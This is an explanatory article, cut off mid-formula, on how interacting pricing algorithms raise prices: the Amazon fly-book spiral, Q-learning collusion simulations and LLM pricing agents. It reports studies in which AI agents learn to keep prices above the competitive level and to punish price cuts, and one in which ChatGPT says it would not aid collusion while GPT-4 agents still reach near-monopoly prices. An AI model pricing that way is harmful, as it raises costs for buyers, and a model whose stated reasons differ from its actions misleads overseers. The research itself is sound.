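# Unintended consequences of interacting pricing and trading algorithms

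## What goes wrong when automated sellers and traders react to one another?

Airlines, hotels and online shops have for years used pricing algorithms to set prices, and investment firms have used trading algorithms to place orders on financial markets. Each algorithm is an agent that acts for one owner, with little or no human approval of each decision. Most markets with one agent soon have several, and each then responds partly to the prices the others set. This can produce outcomes that none of the owners chose. Prices have risen into the millions, settled above the competitive level, or crashed and recovered within minutes.

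### A book for $23.7 million

An early and unusually well-documented case occurred on Amazon in April 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 (prices repeated in Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day*, 2011). Eisen thought it was a joke until he saw that both sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were large and established. When he reloaded the page the next day, each new copy cost nearly $2.8 million.

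Eisen kept watching and found that once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. According to a CNN report quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), Eisen followed this from 8 to 18 April. On the last day, the more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93. That price is consistent with the pattern, since applying both multipliers ten times to $2,198,177.95 gives $23.7 million.

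On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed. Bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April. The old multipliers do not produce that figure from $106.23, so one of the rules had probably changed by then.

The algebra takes two lines. Let *a* be profnath's multiplier and *b* bordeebook's:

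- profnath's new price = *a* × bordeebook's old price
- bordeebook's new price = *b* × profnath's new price = *a* × *b* × bordeebook's old price

One full round therefore multiplies the price by *ab*, and *n* rounds multiply it by (*ab*)ⁿ. Here *ab* is 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so the price rises by nearly 27% a round. A book that starts at $100 reaches about $840,000 after 38 rounds and passes $1 million in the 39th. The price grows until something outside the loop stops it if *ab* is greater than 1, shrinks towards zero if *ab* is less than 1, and stays the same if *ab* is exactly 1.

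Whether the price rises or falls depends on both sellers' multipliers. Profnath's rule was to undercut its rival, and if that rival had added 0.1% instead of 27%, the price would have slowly fallen. In *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, the bookseller Dan Gregory (2011) described two shortcuts that novices take when they find someone else's copy listed at $50. They list theirs at $49 to look like the bargain, or at $55 to look like the better copy. Those are multipliers of 0.98 and 1.10, and their effect on prices depends on how they are paired.

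| Multipliers of the two sellers | Product | A $100 price after 39 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 and 1.270589 (the 2011 listings) | 1.268 | about $1.07 million |
| 0.98 and 1.10 (one undercuts, one overprices) | 1.078 | about $1,870 |
| 0.9983 and 1.001 (a tiny cut, a tinier markup) | 0.9993 | about $97 |
| 0.98 and 0.98 (both undercut) | 0.960 | about $21 |

The last row shows the common case. According to Gregory, the prices of most automatically priced used books fall as sellers undercut one another, often to a penny, with the seller earning a little on the postage. The fly book drew attention because its price rose instead.

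### Sensible rules, and a result nobody wanted

Eisen could see only the prices, so the sellers' motives are his inference. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small margin. Bordeebook's rule is odder, since it meant that a cheaper new copy was always listed on the same page. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not have the book. He suggests that it relied on its much longer feedback record to attract buyers and would have to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order, so it needed to charge well above the going price. Pricing experts whom Fortune (2020) consulted nine years later also blamed computers programmed to compete with each other.

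Either rule would work against a fixed price. Each program had a local objective, which is a goal, such as its owner's profit, that leaves out effects on everyone else. Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that one party's action brings to others and that the party has no reason to count. Each time profnath's program repriced the book, it changed the number from which bordeebook's program would calculate, and profnath's rule didn't account for that. The harm was trivial here because a reader could still buy a used copy for $35.54. The same structure does more damage where buyers have no cheap alternative, or where the programs reprice shares that pension funds own.

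Eisen also remarked that neither program had a sanity check. Many commercial tools let sellers set minimum and maximum prices. A maximum would have stopped the climb, but it would not have brought the price back to a sensible level. If bordeebook had capped its price at $500, the two copies would have settled at $500 and $499.15.

### Why owners automate anyway

Sellers commonly use pricing algorithms. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of about a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. Most of these tools are simple. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual "repricer" as a set of if-then rules that a seller fills in on a dashboard. If a rival is cheaper, the repricer matches the rival's price or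 undercuts it by a chosen amount. Otherwise, it holds or raises the seller's price. In online retail, such rules remain far more common than programs that learn.

Automated pricing also benefits buyers. Gregory's shop prices every book by hand and cannot afford to sell any for under $10 because of the time each one takes. Sellers with repricing programs can offer books for a penny. *AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists wider benefits: lower costs, fewer human errors, easier entry for new sellers, prices that follow changes in supply and demand, and tailored offers that let more customers afford some goods. In financial markets, automation lets dealers update their offers across thousands of securities at little cost, which can make trading cheaper for everyone else.

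So the presence of an algorithm is weak evidence of whether a market is working badly. Judging that requires a benchmark for what competition would have produced.

### The competitive price and the monopoly price

The standard benchmark comes from a model of price competition named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand, in which sellers choose their prices at the same time and buyers respond. Hillenbrand and colleagues built a small market based on this model. Two sellers with no costs each pick a whole-number price from 2 to 10. Each period, the cheaper seller sells one unit, and a coin flip settles ties.

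Suppose both sellers charge 10. Each sells half the time and earns 5 on average. A seller who drops to 9 gets every sale and earns 9, so charging 10 is not stable in a single period. The same reasoning applies to every price from 9 down to 3. When both charge 2, each earns 1 on average, and neither can do better because 2 is the lowest price allowed and a seller who charges more earns nothing. Both charging 2 is therefore the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. A monopolist would charge 10, and so would a cartel, a group of sellers who set prices together as if they were one firm.

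A price is supracompetitive if it is above the one-period Nash equilibrium, whatever the cause. Bichler and colleagues point out that when products differ, so that some buyers will pay more for the one they like, the Nash price is itself above the cost of production. A sizable profit margin therefore does not prove that competition has failed.

To compare markets with different costs and customers, researchers often convert profits to a common scale, the profit index:

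profit index = (observed profit − Nash profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The index is 0 at the Nash profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. In the small market those profits are 1 and 5 per seller, so two sellers who earn 3 each have an index of 0.5. A high price does not always bring a high profit. As far as anyone knows, for example, nobody bought the fly book at its extremely high price.

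Sellers who compete repeatedly can sustain prices that they could not sustain in a single period. Hillenbrand and colleagues calculate that when the same two sellers meet for 50 periods and each must fix its rule in advance, any price from 2 to 10 can be an equilibrium. Suppose one seller starts at 10, keeps its price while it is winning the sale and matches its rival when it is losing. If the rival cuts its price to 9, it earns 4 more in that period, but the two then share sales at 9, and the rival earns half a unit less in each later period than it would have at 10. The cut therefore loses money overall if more than eight such periods remain. High prices are enforced collusion when they last because rivals would punish anyone who deviated. Studies of pricing programs still use the one-period Nash price as their baseline because sellers would charge it if there were no later periods.

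### How an order moves a price

A financial exchange has an order book instead of a single posted price. The book lists every standing offer to buy or sell, with its price and quantity. Much of it comes from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices.

Suppose the order book holds bids for 100 shares at $10.00, 200 at $9.98 and 500 at $9.90. A trader who sells 100 shares gets $10.00 for each, but one who sells 500 uses up the first two bids and part of the third, and gets $9.95 on average. The shortfall is due to price impact, the amount by which an order moves the price against the trader who places it. If the market maker behind the $9.90 bid withdraws and the next bid is at $9.00, the same 500 shares sell for $9.59 on average, and the latest price is $9.00. The market has lost liquidity, its capacity to absorb an order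 without a large change in price. The price has fallen 10% although nothing has happened to the company, and any program that responds to falling prices can now react to that fall.

### Three patterns

In runaway feedback, algorithms react to one another's outputs, and each round of reactions makes the price movement larger. This is how the fly book came to be priced at $23 million. In trading, the loop usually pushes prices down. Sales lower the price, and the lower price triggers more sales or leads market makers to withdraw, as happened in the US stock market's crash and rebound of May 2010. Runaway feedback is at least easy to notice, because it produces extreme prices.

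Stable but harmful prices give no such signal, because a buyer cannot tell whether a price is above the competitive level without knowing costs and demand. Programs that learn by trial and error, such as those using Q-learning, have reached such prices in simulations, but fixed rules can do it too. Hillenbrand and colleagues recruited 966 people online, who wrote if-then pricing rules and played in pairs. Average prices were above the competitive price of 2 even when the dashboard offered no advice. A short warning against "price wars" raised them. They were highest when the dashboard offered a one-click rule that starts at 10 and copies the rival's price, along with a note that both sellers would profit if both used it. The participants were not professional sellers and the stakes were a few pounds, so the size of the effect may not carry over to Amazon. The experiment does show that the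 designer of a pricing tool can change prices across a market without restricting which prices sellers can set.

In simultaneous reactions, agents respond alike to the same event because their owners bought the same software or trained on the same data. The agents need not respond to one another. One fund that sells 500 shares on bad news barely moves the price, but if a hundred funds do so in the same second, they exhaust the order book and each gets a far worse price than its program would have predicted from its own order. Their sales can also start a feedback loop, so the patterns overlap in practice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes similar problems in a much broader catalogue, with separate entries for feedback loops, collusion in markets and correlated failures among similar systems.

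All of these differ from a fault inside one program. A misplaced decimal point gives a wrong price even when rivals' prices don't change, and the owner can find it by testing the program alone. The book-pricing rules pass that test, because against a fixed price of $100 they always return $99.83 and $127.06, as written. It is fair to call the missing price limit a fault in each program, but it did no harm until the two programs began reacting to each other. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers still test AI systems in isolation, and such tests cannot find problems that arise only when systems interact.

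These unintended outcomes also differ from a cartel that people agreed on. In 2016 the CMA found that two online sellers of posters had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The sellers intended to keep prices high, and the CMA calls such conduct unambiguously illegal. Bichler and colleagues, by contrast, use *algorithmic collusion* to mean that learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive benchmark although nobody programmed them to. That definition requires neither an agreement nor a threat of punishment, and many of the disputes in this field arise because it differs from the everyday meaning of "collusion".

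## How can learning programs arrive at high prices without agreeing to?

People wrote the repricing rules described so far, but a learning program starts without a rule and works one out from the profits its prices bring. In simulated markets, pairs of these programs have repeatedly ended up charging well above the competitive price, although nobody told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. As with fixed rules, this is partly because a price cut can cost a seller more in later periods than it gains immediately.

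### What a price cut gains and what it costs

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up the simulated market that many later studies have reused. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, and each unit costs 1 to make. Sales follow a logit formula, which turns the two prices into the share of buyers who choose each product:

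seller 1's share = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 2 stands for the quality of the product, the 0.25 for how much buyers differ in taste, and the final 1 for the option of buying neither. A seller's profit is its share times the amount by which its price exceeds 1.

A seller who raises its price earns more on each sale but loses buyers. Its best price, given its rival's, satisfies *p* − 1 = 0.25 ÷ (1 − its own share). If both sellers charge 1.473, each has a share of 0.471, and 0.25 ÷ 0.529 is 0.473. Neither gains by changing its price, so this is the Nash equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both products would lose nothing when a buyer switched from one to the other, only when a buyer left, so its best price satisfies *p* − 1 = 0.25 ÷ (the share who buy neither). The monopoly price is 1.925, where that share is 0.2703 and 0.25 ÷ 0.2703 is 0.925.

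Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and one considers a cut. If the other stays at 1.925, the most profitable price for a single period is 1.662.

| Own price and rival's price | Own share of buyers | Own profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.473 and 1.473 (Nash) | 0.471 | 0.223 |
| 1.925 and 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.365 | 0.337 |
| 1.662 and 1.925 (undercutting) | 0.622 | 0.412 |
| 1.925 and 1.662 (being undercut) | 0.217 | 0.201 |

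In a single period the cut pays. In a repeated market, the answer depends on what the rival does next and on how much the seller cares about later profits. The discount factor, δ, measures the second of these: a profit of 1 next period counts as δ today. Suppose the rival answers any cut by charging the Nash price for ever, which leaves the other seller nothing better than the Nash price too. To four decimal places, the two plans are worth:

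- keeping the price at 1.925: 0.3375 ÷ (1 − δ)
- cutting once, then Nash for ever: 0.4117 + δ × 0.2229 ÷ (1 − δ)

Keeping the high price is worth more than cutting it when the discount factor δ exceeds (0.4117 − 0.3375) ÷ (0.4117 − 0.2229), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues gave their agents a discount factor of 0.95, which makes keeping the high price worth 6.75 and cutting it worth 4.65.

This works without any promise between the sellers, as long as each expects low prices to follow a cut. But the calculation doesn't explain where that expectation comes from, and many other combinations of price and punishment pass the same test. The sellers still have to arrive at one of them, and the programs in these experiments start without knowing the demand formula, the rival's costs or even that price wars exist.

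### Learning a price by trial and error

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price. Each cell holds the program's current estimate of the total discounted profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation. In this market, a situation is the pair of prices that the sellers charged last period. This one-period memory is enough to show whether someone has just cut a price, but not how long a price war has lasted. With 15 allowed prices, spaced evenly from 1.43 to 1.97, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 cells.

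After each period, the program revises the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Take α = 0.15 and suppose that both sellers charged 1.78 last period, which earned each of them 0.323. The agent now tries 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.78, and its profit rises to 0.352. Say that the old estimate for this move was 6.40, and that the best estimate in the situation it leads to is 6.10. The new estimate is

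0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.352 + 0.95 × 6.10) = 5.440 + 0.922 = 6.362

The estimate has fallen even though the cut raised the period's profit, because the program had already recorded a low value for the situation that follows a cut, perhaps after earlier price wars. The formula has no term for retaliation, so the rival's reaction affects the estimate only through that recorded value. Enough such updates can make undercutting look worse than staying at 1.78, which is worth 0.323 ÷ 0.05 = 6.46 if both sellers stay there for ever.

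To fill in the table, the program must also try prices that look bad. Calvano and colleagues had each agent choose a random price with a probability that started at 100% and shrank steadily. The rest of the time, the agent picked the price with the highest estimate. In the setting they studied most closely, the probability of a random choice fell to 67% after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

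Mathematicians have proved that a single Q-learning program in a stable environment finds the best policy if it explores enough. That proof does not apply when a rival is also learning. A price cut from 1.78 to 1.66 might bring no reaction early on, while the same cut 200,000 periods later might start a price war, so the program's table partly reflects how the rival used to behave. Nothing guarantees that the two programs will settle down, or that each will end up with a best reply to the other, so researchers run the simulation and check afterwards. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) provides some theory by deriving conditions under which high prices persist among any number of Q-learning sellers, along with a minimum probability that such prices emerge. In that model, prices lock in once experimentation ends.

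### High prices, and what follows a forced cut

Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed of exploration, and ran 1,000 sessions for each. Nearly all sessions settled, meaning neither agent's preferred price in any situation changed for 100,000 periods in a row. On a profit index where 0 is the Nash profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, the average ranged from about 0.70 to 0.90 across the combinations, and it was 0.85 in the setting they examined in detail. Both agents charged the same constant price in only 28% of those sessions. In the others, they held different prices or moved through short price cycles.

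High profits alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions that make punishment worthwhile. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, just under the threshold calculated above, the index dropped to 0.16, and the coarse price grid could account for about 0.12 of that. Agents with no memory of past prices, which cannot react to a price cut, also earned little more than the competitive profit. Oddly, the index rose slightly when they lowered the discount factor further. They attribute this rise to a side effect on the speed of learning.

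To test the agents' reactions directly, they then let a session settle, forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, and let both follow their learned rules afterward. The other agent responded by cutting its price about 13%, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The agent that had made the forced cut then set its price just above its rival's. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases, and the average loss was 3% to 4% of discounted profit.

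This is much milder than permanent retaliation, and prices stay above 1.473 throughout. It still deters undercutting because the best possible undercut from 1.78 gains only about 0.032. A single period in which both sellers charge 1.54 earns each of them 0.250 instead of 0.323, a loss of more than twice that gain. Permanent retaliation never appeared in the experiment. Calvano and colleagues point out that it would fail here because random exploration would eventually trigger it and trap the pair at low prices. When the forced cut was small, both agents priced below it in the next period before recovering. Calvano and colleagues take this overshooting as evidence of punishment, since a system that was merely drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first. Other researchers dispute that reading, and prices in some simulated markets have stayed high without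 any punishment.

The high prices also survived most changes to the market:

| Change to the two-seller market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.76 |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

Extra sellers make collusion harder in theory, but they also make learning harder. The table of estimates grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four. Harder learning explains some of the fall in the index, since setting the agents to learn more slowly and explore more raised the three-seller figure to about 0.75. Unequal costs lowered joint profit for a different reason. In the monopoly outcome, the low-cost seller would sell more and the high-cost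 seller less, but the agents could not compensate each other and settled on prices that gave the high-cost seller a disproportionate share of the gain. Random entry and exit disrupted collusion the most. Fewer than a tenth of those sessions ended with each agent playing a best reply to the other, and price cuts were often profitable.

### Sellers who take turns

Real sellers rarely reprice at the same instant. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two Q-learning agents take turns setting prices, each holding its price fixed while the other moved. The products were identical, so the cheaper seller took every sale. Both agents had zero costs and chose from seven prices from 0 to 1. Each agent observed only its rival's current price. It needed no memory of its own past prices, because an undercut rival could respond to the price still in effect.

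After 500,000 periods, 667 of Klein's 1,000 runs had reached a collusive equilibrium, meaning profits were above his competitive benchmark and neither agent could gain by changing its rule alone. In 241 of those, the pair earned the full monopoly profit. When Klein forced one agent to cut its price in these 241 runs, prices spiralled downwards for a few periods and then jumped back to the monopoly level. The agent that made the cut lost money overall.

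With 25 possible prices instead of seven, almost no runs reached an equilibrium. Prices moved in cycles, with the agents undercutting each other in small steps until one of them jumped back to a high price and the undercutting resumed. Within each run, the same agent always made the costly jump, and its rival profited from it. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark. Klein's agents can therefore keep prices high even when they have many prices to choose from, but stable high prices backed by punishment largely depend on having only a few. Calvano and colleagues found that the number of possible prices mattered less in their market, where the index was still 0.70 with 100 possible prices.

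### Would this happen outside a simulation?

In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle. That is about eight years if sellers reprice every five minutes, or 97 years if they reprice every hour, during which costs, products and competitors would all change. The programs would also be losing money on random prices throughout.

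*Artificial Collusion*, a paper in *Management Science*, makes the sharpest version of this criticism. It finds that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's own objective. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 gives a profit 100 periods away a weight of 0.6%, so a reward that arrives after hundreds of thousands of periods has almost no weight in its objective. The paper also objects that the simulated sellers all start using the same algorithm at the same moment, with the same settings and list of prices, even though the first alternative rule tested in the paper earns more. It argues that firms are unlikely to synchronise like this by accident, and that doing so on purpose would amount to an agreement.

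Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of the complaint that learning takes too long. Long before the agents settled, profits began to rise above the level that random exploration alone would produce. Firms could also train a program in a simulator before using it, as developers do with chess programs. To test this, Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with agents they had not trained with. The profit index fell at once from 0.85 to about 0.20. When the agents stopped exploring but kept learning, they regained most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time.

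Much of that recovery depends on learning at live prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and rematched the agents with learning switched off. Their index, which uses prices instead of profits, fell by 80%, from 0.67 to 0.13. The agents had mostly learned how to deal with one particular partner. A firm that trains its program against a copy of itself should therefore not expect the program to cooperate with a competitor's on the first day. Bichler and colleagues likewise cite a study in which collusion broke down once the trained policies were used outside the training environment.

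Klein reports similar results when the two agents have different learning rates, but both were still Q-learners. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put trained agents in markets with people. The agents had learned against one another beforehand and kept their strategies fixed during the experiment. With two sellers, all-algorithm markets were more collusive than all-human markets, while markets with one algorithm and one person had prices similar to all-human markets. With three sellers, a single algorithm made the market more competitive than an all-human one. Prices could exceed the all-human level only once most of the sellers used algorithms, and mainly when the people were inexperienced. The risk therefore seems to rise with the share of firms that adopt such programs, and one early adopter may do no harm.

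It is uncertain how many firms have adopted these programs. Klein considers it unlikely that any commercial tool relies on Q-learning alone, and Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that the method is widespread in pricing. Werner cites published accounts of the Chinese retailer Alibaba and a Chinese hotel group using reinforcement learning, the broader family of trial-and-error methods. He also cites a survey in which 27% of third-party pricing tools were self-learning, according to their vendors. A self-learning tool need not resemble the agents in these experiments.

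If a smarter program can exploit a Q-learner, firms have a reason to drop Q-learning before it settles on high prices. Calvano and colleagues calculated how much each trained agent could have gained by switching to the best possible reply to its partner. In about half the sessions of their main setting, neither agent could gain anything, and the average shortfall was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found far more room for exploitation. A one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92% of their pairs, close to the original result, but the best multi-period plan against a partner's fixed rule gained 17.5% on average. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, though differences in training may explain some of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained these pairs for a fixed two million periods and reset the market every 10,000, although they also reran their tests on five pairs trained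 without resets until their behaviour was stable. The 17.5% also assumes full knowledge of the rival's rule, which a real competitor would seldom have. Even so, testing a forced one-period price cut is not enough to show that deviating is never profitable.

### Faster learners

Q-learning is slow partly because it treats prices such as 1.66 and 1.70 as unrelated and updates its table one cell at a time. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so one observed profit also changes the estimates for nearby prices. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most researchers in the field expect such methods to make the danger worse, reasoning that if simple programs can learn to collude, complex ones will do it better.

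The results so far are more mixed. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) put two agents that use soft actor-critic into the market of Calvano and colleagues. In this method, one network estimates the value of each price and another chooses prices, with more randomness where the estimates are uncertain. The agents also maximise average profit instead of discounted profit, because an hourly discount factor of 0.95 would make next year's profit effectively worthless. They reached above-competitive prices in about 50,000 periods. If prices are set hourly, that is nearly six years, which is still long but no longer unrealistic.

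The prices were lower, though, and the profit index averaged about 0.30 over 100 runs, against 0.85 for Q-learning. Sellers who picked prices at random from the allowed range would have scored about 0.40, so an index of 0.30 is poor evidence of cooperation by itself. Frick relies more on how the agents react to a price cut. When he forced one agent to undercut for a period, the cut failed to raise that agent's profit in 36% of tests. In those tests the rival's price dropped and both prices then recovered, as they had with Q-learning. But the share had been 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the Nash level, so it doesn't measure how often agents learned to punish. Where a cut did raise profit, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent, so an agent would have had little incentive to look for it.

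With three agents, the index was about 0.25, and 30% of sessions passed the undercutting test. With four agents, it took about 100,000 periods before a sizeable share of price cuts became unprofitable. Frick only partly answers the point about smarter rivals. His simulations assume that both firms have already committed to learning programs, though he notes that this can be a sensible choice if firms are patient or the programs learn quickly. He also makes the usual simplifying assumptions of identical firms, steady demand and no new competitors.

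Frick mentions a much faster case, in which agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, another deep reinforcement learning method, passed an index of 0.80 in around 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. These agents charged high prices whatever the rival did and had not learned to punish, so a competitor could have undercut them freely. Pricing researchers have given this family of methods little attention, although developers now use it to fine-tune large language models.

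## Do pricing agents built on language models do the same?

In many simulated markets they do, and within a few hundred periods instead of hundreds of thousands. A large language model (LLM) is a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and answers written requests in ordinary language. An LLM agent uses such a model to make each pricing decision. It needs no training in the particular market, so it avoids the long learning period that made Q-learning look impractical. Depending on the set-up, LLM agents have held prices near the monopoly level, let them drift above it, or undercut one another into bankruptcy.

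So far the evidence comes from simulations. Delta Airlines has announced that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares, but Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that LLM pricing is too recent to have produced public data at scale.

### How the agent gets from text to a price

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built the design that later studies have adapted. Each period, each seller's agent sends the model a text that contains:

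- an instruction to maximise the seller's profit in the long run
- the cost of a unit, and a line that discourages extremely high prices
- a table of up to 100 past periods, with both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits
- the plans and insights that the model wrote down in the previous period

The model replies with its reasoning, a new set of notes and a price. The simulation calculates sales from the two prices, adds a row to the table and starts the next period.

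The model keeps no memory between these requests and does not change during the experiment. A plan to try 1.90 for five periods and then return to 1.80 is lost unless the model writes it down. Unlike a Q-learning program, an LLM has already been trained on a large amount of text about prices, competitors and price wars before its first decision, and it only has to learn how this market responds.

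### Two prompts that differ by a few lines

Fish and colleagues put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The Nash price there is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The agents did not know the demand formula or that their rival was a program, and they could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions did not mention retaliation or price wars.

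The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 periods each (twelve and a half days if sellers reprice hourly). Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. One, called here the profit prompt, also warned against actions that undermine profitability. The other, the volume prompt, allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more.

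With the volume prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and the profit index was about 0.55. The profit prompt led to clearly higher prices, in some runs above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit prompt whether a lower price than the competitor's sells more, they consistently answered yes, so they were not missing this information.

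A merchant could easily write either prompt without thinking of raising prices across the market. Asking the model first would not help much. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not and that collusion is illegal.

Prices also stayed above the Nash level when demand fluctuated randomly and when one product was better than the other. In theory, telling the agents that early profit is worth more than late profit should weaken collusion, but the average price was 1.685, almost the same as before. The agents' notes mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the new sentence in the prompt drew attention to the future.

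Because GPT-4 is now an old model, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit gives an index of about 0.43. Profits were well below GPT-4's near-monopoly level, but the much more capable model still did not compete prices down to the Nash level.

### Do the agents' notes affect their prices?

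An LLM's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The agents in these experiments often warn against price wars in their notes, and do so more often under the profit prompt, but this alone does not show that the warnings keep prices high.

Fish and colleagues tested this by replaying part of finished runs. They picked a period between the 2nd and the 13th, replaced one agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, taken from another run, and let the agent set its price again. Over 3,024 replays, the price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run. The rise was 0.058 under the volume prompt and 0.020 under the profit prompt, where agents were presumably already inclined to avoid price wars.

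Deleting the old notes is unlikely to explain the price change, because a companion test deleted them in the same way but inserted a sentence about undercutting, and prices fell by 0.038. So the content of the notes affects the price. The effect is small compared with the 0.22 gap between the volume prompt's average price and the Nash price, but a replay measures only one period's response, and the notes could have a larger effect over a whole run.

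The evidence that these agents also punish price cuts is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price moves with its own and its rival's prices in the previous period. When a rival cuts its price by 10 cents, the agent's price in the next period falls by about 1 cent under the profit prompt and about a fifth of a cent under the volume prompt. If both sellers charge 1.78 and one permanently drops to 1.66, the profit-prompt estimates imply that the other would eventually come down to about 1.76, and the undercutter would earn 0.34 a period instead of 0.32. Such a mild reaction would not deter a seller who knew about it. The agents may be avoiding a price war that would not have happened, which is why other researchers have forced price cuts on such agents to see what follows.

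### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested whether prices stay high when sellers are less alike or more numerous. They used an open version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and ran each market ten times. Each run ended after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds in a row.

Two sellers met this condition after 195 rounds on average, three after 208 and four after 542, while five never met it. These counts include the 100 rounds of agreement, so two sellers began to agree after about 95 rounds.

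The condition measures agreement, though, not how high the price is. Keppo and colleagues compare every market with the two-seller Nash price of 1.47, but the Nash price falls as sellers are added. The table instead uses the Nash and monopoly prices that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Rounds until prices agreed | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Price above Nash |
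|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | not within 1,000 | 1.51 (lowest price in round 1,000) | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers settled on exactly the monopoly price, 2.00, though they might have chosen it only because it is a round number. With four sellers, the price was as far above the competitive level as with two. Even the five sellers that never agreed on a price did not compete hard. Adding sellers clearly made it harder for the agents to agree on one price, but buyers gained less than the failure to agree suggests.

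### Sellers with different goals, data or software

In tests with two sellers, Keppo and colleagues changed one feature of the pair at a time. They told "patient" agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and "myopic" agents to use a factor of 0, which means only the current round counts. They repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, with five runs per test.

| Pair of sellers | Average price, DeepSeek | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
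|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| Both patient, one on a smaller model | 1.78 | – |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| LLM agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | – |
| LLM agent and a Q-learner with fixed rules | 1.51 | – |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | 1.05 |

With DeepSeek, most differences between the sellers cut the gap between the price and the lower Nash level by at least half, but using a smaller model for one seller did not. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model held its price fairly steady, the smaller one gradually learned to follow that price, and the larger one then set its price a few cents below the smaller one's.

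The effect of hidden prices has a basis in theory. Suppose a rival notices a price cut with probability ρ and then charges the Nash price for ever. Keeping the high price pays if the discount factor is at least

gain from one cut ÷ (gain from one cut + ρ × loss per period of price war)

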